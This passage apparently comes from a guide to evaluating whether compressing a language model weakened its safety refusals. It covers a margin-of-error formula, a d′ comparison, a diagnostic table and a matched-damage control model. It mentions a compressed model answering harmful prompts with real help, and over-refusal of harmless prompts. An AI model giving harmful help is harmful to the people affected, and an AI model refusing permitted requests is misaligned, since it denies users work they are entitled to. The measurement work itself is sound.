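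The change has its own margin, which depends on how many prompts switched. If b prompts stopped drawing a refusal and c started to, the change is (c − b)/n and its margin is about

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For the harmful prompts, b is 40 and c is 6, so the fall is 17 points, and the true value probably lies between 11 and 23. For the harmless prompts, a change of one point could easily be chance. Because d′ falls from about 3.0 to 2.3, a general shift toward answering would not account for the loss.

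The 40 replies that stopped being refusals need the closest reading. If 30 of them give real help with the harmful request, the model has switched from refusing to answering harmfully on 15% of the harmful prompts. If 30 are nonsense, the model has mainly lost its ability to write coherently.

The capability test should require written answers, because multiple-choice tests can miss severe damage. Two hundred mathematics problems and a test of instruction following would be enough, with the margin of error calculated by the same formula. On any multiple-choice test, only points above the score expected from guessing should count.

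| Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Other abilities | New replies to harmful prompts | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer | About the same | About the same | Coherent and harmful | Lost alignment |
| Fewer | Fewer | About the same | Coherent | A general shift towards answering |
| Fewer | Any change | Much worse | Often incoherent | General damage |
| More | More | The same or worse | Refusals | Over-refusal |

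Many compressed models will fall between these rows, losing some refusal and some ability. The developer can then make a comparison model by randomly removing parts of the original until its mathematics score matches the compressed model's. Suppose both solve 50% of the problems, down from 60%. If the comparison model also refuses about 75% of the harmful prompts, general damage is enough to explain the loss of refusal. If it still refuses 90%, the compression has removed something that mattered more for refusal than for mathematics.
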